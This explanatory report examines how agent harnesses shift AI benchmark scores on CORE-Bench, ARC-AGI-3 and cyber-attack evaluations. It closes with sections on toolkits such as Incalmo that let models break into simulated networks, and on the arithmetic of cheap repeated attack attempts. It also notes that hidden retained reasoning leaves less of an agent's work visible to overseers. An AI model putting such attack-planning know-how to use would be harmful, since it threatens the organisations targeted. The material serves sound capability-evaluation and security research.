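The best-known result on HAL comes from CORE-Bench Hard. On this test, the agent receives the code and data from a published paper, installs the required software, runs the analysis and answers questions about the results. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, HAL's specialist harness for the test. About a week later, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code.

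The team confirmed this in its December 2025 account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table gives the scores the team reported for four Claude models, with costs from HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% for $100 | 47% for $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% for $412 | 42% for $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% for $92 | 62% for $68 |
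| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% for $169 | 78% for $87 |

With Opus 4.5, each solved task cost about $2.50 in Claude Code and $8.90 in CORE-Agent. These costs exclude the discount AI companies give for text a model has recently processed, so real bills may differ. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks, so a single task changes it by 2.2 points. Opus 4.1 scored nine points lower in Claude Code, a result Donahue left out when he wrote that Claude Code won every time.

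Carlini also found that the grading program rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and that some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one whose data had disappeared from the internet. These changes raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for that run, so the fair comparison on the old test is still between the uncorrected scores of 42% and 78%.

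In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the HAL team went through the test again and found worse problems. In 20 of the original tasks, an agent could get the answer from files that already existed, without reproducing anything. The corrected version has 39 tasks, and the results look quite different:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode (open source) | The developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
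| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

The gap for Opus 4.5 is now under eight points, or three tasks. Its score with CORE-Agent almost doubled between the two versions of the test, although the model was the same and the harness nominally so. Faulty or unsuitable tasks may therefore have lowered the original score as much as CORE-Agent did, but the mix of tasks changed too much to be sure.

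Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, but CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task and Claude Code had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures with the two Opus models were timeouts. In one, the agent had already calculated the right answer when time ran out.

GPT-5.4 is the clearest case of a harness lowering a model's score. It scored 44 points higher in Codex than in CORE-Agent, far more than chance would explain on 39 tasks. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read results from the image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, often after failing to run the paper's code properly. Across all models and harnesses, agents that found and fixed the cause of a fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program from scratch. Agents in Codex chose the direct fix much more often.

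GPT-5.4 recovered most of the 44 points in OpenCode, which has no special connection to OpenAI, though a higher reasoning setting helped. CORE-Agent was evidently a bad match for GPT-5.4. A routine update can also create a mismatch. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later version, where it ended its attempts sooner and ran about a third fewer commands.

The original jump from 42% to 78% nearly doubled the public score within days, without a new model. This resembles the surprise that people fear from an overhang, but anyone using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code already had access to that ability. The jump mainly surprised people who relied on the leaderboard, and testing with a better harness would have prevented the surprise.

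### Similar scores with different token counts

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open-source harnesses that programmers use. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, attempted the same 50 command-line tasks in each harness, with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task.

| Harness | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
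|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The success rates for each model are within eight percentage points of each other, and most of the differences are well within the margin of error. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40. These counts include tokens used in failed attempts, so they measure the total number of tokens a user pays for per success.

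The factor of 40 may partly be an accounting error. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn. The instructions alone could take up that much, and agents normally resend them every turn. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out resent text. Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for both OpenHands and OpenCode, and those two differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. They also cite an independent comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which Opus 4.5 used 257 million input tokens in one harness and 3.9 million in another. The run that used fewer tokens scored six points higher. Large savings therefore seem possible even if Goose's figure is wrong.

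Agents also failed in different ways depending on the harness. With both models, agents in Goose tended to stop when they were stuck, those in OpenHands often submitted wrong answers, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. This matters to anyone supervising an agent, because a wrong answer that looks finished takes effort to detect.

Only six of the 50 tasks were about security, and no harness solved more than 17% of them. The study therefore can't show whether the choice of harness matters more for hacking.

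### When spending looks like better tooling

Some harnesses score well because they let the model do more work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the same models' limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. Developers whose new harness used ten times as many tokens and scored 25% higher could easily credit its design instead of the extra tokens.

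Extra spending helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Raising a model's reasoning setting doesn't always help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, accuracy stayed the same or fell.

AISI also found that newer models gained more from a large token budget. On its hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14 hours. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both a capability's current level and how fast it is growing.

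The token budget also determines whether waste affects the score. An agent that uses ten times more tokens than necessary can still finish if the limit is generous, so the waste only raises the cost, but with a tight limit it runs out of tokens and fails. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so differences in cost can become differences in accuracy on longer tasks.

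This helps reconcile HAL's results with METR's. METR kept token budgets equal and, like Vats and Golev, compared only well-developed general harnesses. The large differences on HAL appear when the baseline is poor or badly matched to the model, when a harness was designed for the benchmark, or when the comparison is about cost. Where a good general harness already exists, further improvements will probably be mostly in cost.

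### What cheaper agents mean for risk

A lower price changes who can use a capability and how often. AISI warns that capabilities once too expensive to use may become affordable as token prices fall, and a harness that costs less to run has the same effect.

The price of tokens may already be a minor obstacle to a single attack. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for that model, so 30 million would cost about $150. Many criminals could afford that, so a cheaper harness would matter more to someone who wants to attack hundreds of targets.

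Cheap attempts can also make up for low reliability. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a working attack each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, someone who can afford 40 of them has a chance of success of

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. But hacking suits this approach because the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

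Cheaper agents let AI companies run more experiments for the same money, which could turn a one-time saving into a growth effect. The tasks in CORE-Bench are a small part of what researchers do, but agents already help with them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a study in which five of its own authors reproduced results from 20 papers, half of the time with GPT-5.4 in Codex. They took 2.1 times as long without it. They had designed the study and knew when they had the agent's help, so people with no stake in the result need to confirm the size of the gain.

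### Training models in their harnesses, and harness theft

The HAL team had two explanations for Opus 4.5's success in Claude Code. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well there, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent fits neither explanation well.

Gundlach and colleagues still expect companies to gain from developing models and harnesses together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and also adapt Claude Code to Claude's strengths, using access to the model that no outsider has. They admit their data can't show that this has helped yet. If it does help, an independent company's harness could work less well with each new Claude model, and the company couldn't afford to train its own model to fit the harness.

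They therefore think harnesses are more likely to concentrate the AI industry than to help small developers catch up. A good harness could let a cheap model compete with an expensive one, but they expect the best harnesses to become costly to develop and to help the strongest models most. Concentration would give a government fewer companies to supervise for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders would see less of the progress in tooling.

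Gundlach and colleagues argue that harnesses may need protection from theft much as model weights do, and note that the code behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. One leak could improve many models at once if the harness works well with any model, but a thief would need both the harness and the model if each works well only with the other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company could make a stolen harness less useful by having it rely on services that only the company or other legitimate organisations can reach.

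Leaking a general programming harness is probably not very dangerous, since free alternatives such as OpenCode already come fairly close. For the same reason, someone who steals a model's weights could get much of its ability by using an open-source harness, so protecting the harness is a poor substitute for protecting the weights. Leaking a specialist harness that made attacks much cheaper or more reliable would be more serious, especially if it worked with models that anyone can download.

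## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: two scores for one model

HAL's results suggest that once a good general harness exists, a better one mostly saves money. A September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games, looks like an exception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one simple harness and 98.6% in another, and the higher-scoring run was also cheaper. Neither harness let the model run code. The main difference was how much information Astra could carry over from one move to the next.

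### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the test in March 2026. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

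Agents score higher the fewer actions they need. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels carry more weight, and an agent that beats the person earns a small bonus, though no game can score above 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

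This means the result isn't a success rate. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or by playing some games perfectly and failing others. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people have solved all of them.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 each. ARC Prize tests companies' models on one of the hidden sets, which it calls semi-private because the games have to pass through the companies' servers. At launch, no frontier model scored above 1% on it.

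ARC Prize doesn't allow harnesses built for the games in its official results. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on public games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not the harness builders' ingenuity, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. But even the simplest harness determines what the model sees on its next turn.

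### What the official harness discarded

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. ARC Prize had already reviewed 160 recorded attempts by two earlier models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so OpenAI examined Sol's attempts in a similar way. It reported what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

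After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each board takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell, so Sol could see at most about 42 past boards.

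OpenAI's API, the service through which other programs use its models, has a setting for each problem. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the history from one turn to the next. *Compaction* summarizes a long history, much as Codex does, instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it could build on its earlier reasoning.

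OpenAI ran this test itself, on publicly available games, and did not report a separate score for each setting. Chollet accepted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general-purpose settings are fair if every API customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. He recognised that models might then run under different conditions, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

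That headline's claim is weakened by the fact that the two scores come from different sets of games. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public ones.

### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses when OpenAI released it in September. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games.

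| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly changed with effort in the adapter. Astra seems to have needed a lot of reasoning mainly to recover what it had lost since the previous move.

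The bottom row is the most informative because the adapter raised the score by 61 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from better handling of the history, although ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model that can't think privately puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of the difference could also be chance.

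With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Across 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished in less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

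### Did the model or the harness matter more?

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra used the adapter and Sol used the Standard harness, so the comparison credits the new model with everything the adapter contributed. The technology site TNW made the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The effects are easier to separate in a table with one row for each model and one column for each harness. All scores are for the semi-private games at maximum effort.

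| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the model added more points than changing the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points, and then replacing the Standard harness with the adapter added 36.

The order reverses in log-odds, the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues used for HAL. On that scale, the change of model raised the score by about 3.0, from −2.5 to 0.5, and the change of harness raised it by about 3.7, from 0.5 to 4.3. A percentage-point gain counts for more in log-odds when the score is near 100%, where the adapter made its gains. The order also reverses when comparing how much each change reduced the shortfall from a perfect score. The new model reduced it from 92.2 points to 37.3, a factor of about 2.5, and the adapter reduced it from 37.3 to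 1.4, a factor of about 27.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Points suit someone who cares about average performance on the games, while the shortfall matters more to someone who needs an agent that almost never fails. The log-odds here are only an illustration, because they are meant for probabilities, such as the chance of solving a task, and this score combines how many levels an agent finishes with how efficiently it plays them. They are also unstable near 100%. If Astra's adapter score had been 99.9% instead of 98.6%, the harness's effect in log-odds would have been 6.4 instead of 3.7, even though that 1.3-point difference is less than the value of one game out of 55.

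The empty cell also makes it hard to tell how much of the 91-point rise from 7.8% to 98.6% came from the harness, because the answer depends on which change comes first. OpenAI's July test allows a rough guess at the missing score. On the public games, the two settings raised Sol's log-odds by 1.4, and the same rise on the semi-private games would take Sol from 7.8% to about 25%. On that estimate, if the adapter had come first, it would have added 18 points and the new model would have added the other 73. The adapter would also have helped the stronger model more than it helped Sol.

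If the old model in the new harness would beat the new model in the old harness, then the harness mattered more than the model, whatever scale is used. Sol would have to score above 62.7% in the adapter, which looks unlikely, since it scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings. The public games might be harder than the semi-private games, but ARC Prize has contradicted itself about this, calling them easier in its April paper and harder in its later testing policy. Even so, when it checks outside submissions under that policy, it expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other, and Sol would have to gain 24. So the new model probably mattered more than the new harness.

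ARC Prize dates the results for Sol and Astra 55 days apart, so scores in the Standard harness rose by about a point a day. At that rate, the adapter's 36 points equal about five weeks of model progress by the *a/g* formula, less than the two to four months for harnesses on OSWorld. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and progress that fast could not have continued for long because scores can't exceed 100%.

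Later scores don't fill the empty cell. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Sol was still at 7.8%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% must come from the adapter, so comparing scores down the column repeats the mistake in the news reports.

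At the bottom of the list, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, a recent version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. Sol scored in that range in July partly because of its harness, so some of these models may also be more capable than their scores indicate.

### Added ability or restored ability?

One interpretation of the 36 points is that the adapter gives Astra an ability it lacks. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model keep whatever notes it likes. If Astra's notes aren't good enough, that is a weakness in Astra, and software that remembers on its behalf makes up for it. ARC Prize leans this way when it says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions. (It also says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.)

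OpenAI believes the official harness was suppressing an ability the model already had. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work and to continue from a summary when the history gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. A harness that wipes the reasoning after each move puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. Mu and colleagues did something similar to agents by reversing the order of some fields, and the agents' success collapsed.

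In Mu and colleagues' formula, an added ability raises the ceiling C and a restored one reduces the mismatch M. Both are probably happening here. A better memory would help almost any player, but a model never trained to use these features seems unlikely to go from 63% to 99% just because they were turned on. Running the adapter with such a model would help separate the two effects, but nobody seems to have published that test.

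If most of the gain was restored ability, Sol's jump in July gave users little new, because people using Sol in Codex already had both features, and the public score was too low. A test of hacking or AI research could go wrong in the same way, and a developer might then release a model without the safeguards it needed. OpenAI says ARC-AGI-3 wasn't the first public benchmark on which it traced a surprisingly low score to a harness that dropped reasoning. If most of the gain was added ability, it is a level effect for anyone whose agents lack a good memory. It would also spread quickly, since the features are documented and any developer can turn them on.

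ARC Prize predicted in its April paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. It gave the example of chain of thought, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. This has already partly happened with retained reasoning and compaction. They are still tooling, but OpenAI runs them on its own servers and customers only have to choose a setting. As more of the harness moves onto the developer's servers, outsiders will find it harder to test a model without that tooling.

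They will also see less of what an agent is doing. In the Standard harness, everything Astra carries from one move to the next is in its notes, which anyone can read. The notes are terse, but a person watching the game can work out that "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", for example, is a plan to adjust two mechanisms in a particular order. In the adapter, Astra also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Christiano's case for agents depended partly on people being able to read what passes between the steps, and on this test outsiders can read less of it in the harness that works better.

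### Solvers that Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes the design, which is an ordinary coding agent plus a complete log of the game. The agent searches the log with code instead of carrying the whole history in the prompt. On the public games, this simple harness scored within two to four points of the best specialised ones, or beat them, while using about a fifth as many tokens.

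Astra used the sandbox to write programs for each game that read the board, simulated the rules, searched for winning moves and planned ahead. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a pathfinding program, `maze_solver.py`, then wrote a second program with rules for combat and a third that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth compared predictions with what happened on the board. Claude Fable 5 also wrote a checking program in another game, which replayed every logged action to test whether its model of the game predicted the right boards.

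This lowers the value of prebuilt specialised tools. If a model can write a maze solver when it needs one, a ready-made solver saves some tokens but adds little to what the model can do. The model still needs a general environment where it can run code and store files, because it can't write or run its own tools without one. Brilliantov and colleagues found the same difference between specialised and general tools in machine-learning competitions.

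The third-placed entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition is a small example of structure that didn't help. ARC Prize describes the agent as a framework around Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model. The framework could generate several candidate moves, score them and choose one, and it could restrict the model to safe moves when it was unsure, but all of these features were turned off in the entry's best run.

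The games suit a model that writes its own tools unusually well, because their rules are fixed, every move gives immediate feedback, and the model can test its programs against the log. A model can't use the same method to give itself data it has never seen or access to a system that blocks it. Astra also scored 99.9% in the adapter, where it couldn't run code, so ARC-AGI-3 can't show that the programs made it more capable.

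*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished every level and wrote 734 scripts across 25 games when run with the harness from Strands Agents, Amazon Web Services' open-source toolkit for building agents. The Strands team compares this with the 30.16% that ARC Prize verified in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the verified score comes from the 55 semi-private games, while Strands used 25 games, the same number as in the public set. A high score on the public games proves little, since ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

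The Strands team also presents its software as the same minimal harness that developers use in their own products. But the code in its post borrows its log and tools from *PRO-LONG*, whose developers helped ARC Prize test the benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't check outside claims by default, and in late November its list still showed 30.16% for Opus 5. The Strands team's claim is unverified but plausible, because similar harnesses have done well on the public games.

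If a model with a command line can write its own tools in the middle of a task, then choosing not to build a specialised tool achieves less, and building one does less harm. Astra wrote its programs for individual games, so they differ from the lasting changes made by AI systems that redesign their own harnesses. But a capability that comes from such programs is available as soon as someone gives the model a place to run code.

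## Hacking tools and hacking ability

The evidence from office work and puzzle games does not settle the second step in the argument, that better tools also raise dangerous capabilities. Hacking is a good test because several groups have changed an agent's tools while keeping the model the same. In the largest of these experiments, a specialised toolkit let one model break into 37 of 40 test networks, compared with 3 when it had only a command line. Newer models can do some of that work without the toolkit, so part of its effect was to make those abilities available earlier.

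### Naptime and Big Sleep

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to answer with a single input that would make the program fail. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or fix an answer that was nearly right.

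Glazunov and Brand tested several models in Naptime, a harness with tools like those a human researcher uses. The models could look up parts of a program's code, run Python scripts, and use a debugger to see what the program was doing at any chosen point. A separate program checked each answer. Each attempt lasted up to 16 steps, and the models made many separate attempts because they were bad at exploring several ideas within one.

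The table gives scores for 20 attempts per task, and a perfect score is 1. In the overflow tests, the agent has to exploit a program that writes more data than it has reserved space for. In the memory tests, it has to crash a more complicated program. The memory scores come from a corrected version of the tests, which removed a shortcut that had made some tasks too easy.

| Model | Overflow: original prompt | Overflow: Naptime | Memory: original prompt | Memory: Naptime |
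|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure compares Meta's score of 0.05 for a single attempt with a score of 1.00 for ten or more attempts in Naptime. When the number of attempts was the same, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 35-fold with one attempt (from 0.02 to 0.71) and fivefold with 20.

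The tools didn't help every model. With one attempt at the memory tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime than with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggested that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit fully from such an environment, because it has to chain several tool calls without a mistake.

Some of the gain also had little to do with tools. Naptime let the models reason in writing, which the original prompt had forbidden. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the overflow tests rose from 0.26 to 0.72, a larger gain than the whole harness had given it.

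Google then used Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, on real software. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it found an unreported flaw in the database program SQLite, early enough for the developers to fix it before release, according to Simon Willison’s Weblog's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. One discovery without a comparison can't show how much the tools contributed. The team was modest about it too. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes its view that a fuzzer written for the same target would probably have been at least as effective. (A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks.)

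These results are now mostly out of date. In 2024, Project Zero thought models needed substantial progress before such tools could matter to security researchers' daily work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into working exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

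### Incalmo and the 40 networks

To attack an organisation, an attacker breaks into one machine, uses it to reach others, and eventually finds something worth taking. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this on simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Most of the researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and one worked at Anthropic.

The researchers began with existing harnesses. The best was a plain command line with a prompt they had written with an expert's help, but even with it, agents carried out only 1% to 30% of the necessary steps, depending on the model. The agents pursued irrelevant ideas, made mistakes in their commands and lost track of machines they had already broken into. Their prompts also filled up with old output.

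Incalmo separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five high-level actions: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining more control over a machine, looking for information, and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out each action using established methods. Other software records what the agent has learned about the network and suggests routes through it.

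With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks when it used Incalmo and on 3 when it used the command line. A network counted as a success if the agent reached at least one important target in at least one of five attempts. By stricter measures, with Incalmo, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and reached every target on 9. With the command line, it never reached more than 24% of a network's targets. Successful attacks with Incalmo took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

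Incalmo contains attacks on known vulnerabilities, so the model doesn't have to write them, but these attacks were not enough without actions at a level where the models could plan. Singer and colleagues also tested a version that replaced Incalmo's five high-level actions with 19 low-level ones, similar to those its own programs use. None of the 10 models tested with this version succeeded on any network in a subset of 10.

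The agent also needed to carry out actions reliably. Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks tested when it had to perform all five kinds of action itself, with at most ten tries at each, but it succeeded on all three when it took over only the movement between machines.

The choice of model mattered less with Incalmo. Each of the 10 models succeeded on between 6 and 9 of the 10 networks. In a copy of the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 used Incalmo to take the data from every database, while Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, got one file using the command line. This gain is worrying because a rule or safeguard that covers only the most capable models wouldn't apply to a small model with a good toolkit.

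The Incalmo result also differs from METR's finding that more elaborate harnesses added little for agents that already had a command line. Incalmo's programs supplied skills the models lacked, whereas METR's harnesses only organised the models' work.

The gain would be smaller on real networks, because Incalmo covers only published vulnerabilities and nobody was defending the test networks. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers wrote some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind and that attackers would need new ones to threaten real networks. Adding those tools would take security expertise but wouldn't require training a model.

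### When newer models needed less help

Anthropic repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, giving it a command line on a machine with standard security tools but no access to Incalmo. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on the copy of the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 had stopped before finding the target machines in the same set-up, although it could complete the attack with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 still couldn't make meaningful progress without Incalmo on 5 of the 9 networks tested.

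Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that barriers to using AI in fairly autonomous attacks are "rapidly coming down". The pace can be estimated for the Equifax network. Singer and colleagues first published the Incalmo toolkit in January 2025, about eight months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which could sometimes succeed there without it. The equivalent lead for the harnesses on OSWorld was two to four months. Incalmo's lead was longer on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 still needed help.

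Training for defence may have shortened that lead. Anthropic had a small team improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test the security of simulated systems. The team avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware. But testing a network's security involves looking for ways in, so some of what the model learned probably carried over to attacks.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, extended the comparison to Claude Opus 4.6. They used CAI, an open-source security harness and one of those that had failed in Singer and colleagues' tests. On eight networks from the same family, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (hidden files that prove an attacker got in), including every flag on the smaller networks. This isn't a clean measure of progress in the model, because some of the networks had as few as two machines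 and CAI had also changed since the earlier tests.

The same researchers compared three ways of organising the agent on a commercial training network with 27 flags. Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags working alone and 14 when it could start helper agents. A team of agents that could message each other captured 19, but the agents had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. The older Opus 4.5 captured at most 8, but most of its runs broke off early because of lost connections and software faults, so the gap between the models is uncertain. The result for the harness is clearer, since neither extra structure got Opus 4.6 any more verified flags, but it rests on only one run of each setup.

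Agents can also defend a network. On two of the networks, an agent with full control of every machine cut the number of flags Opus 4.6 captured from 6 to 0 and from 20 to 0. A small model that had captured no flags as an attacker defended just as well. But on the larger network, the defending agents succeeded by making every server unreachable, which few companies could tolerate. Mayoral-Vilches and several of his colleagues work for companies with a commercial interest in automated security.

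### A 32-step attack with a fixed budget

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

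Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, so the budget doesn't explain the difference between them. AISI doesn't name the harness it used for the simulation in either account. It probably used the same one throughout, since it presents the results as a comparison of models, but if it improved the harness between tests, that could explain some of the gain.

The increase from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the earlier version had never finished it.

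AISI also tracks how models perform on shorter hacking tasks, using what it calls a simple agent scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It says this set-up understates what models could do with more tokens and better harnesses. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% time horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI kept the set-up simple so that results would be comparable over time, so better tooling is unlikely to explain the trend. Most of the improvement must come from the models, including whatever they learned about using tools in training.

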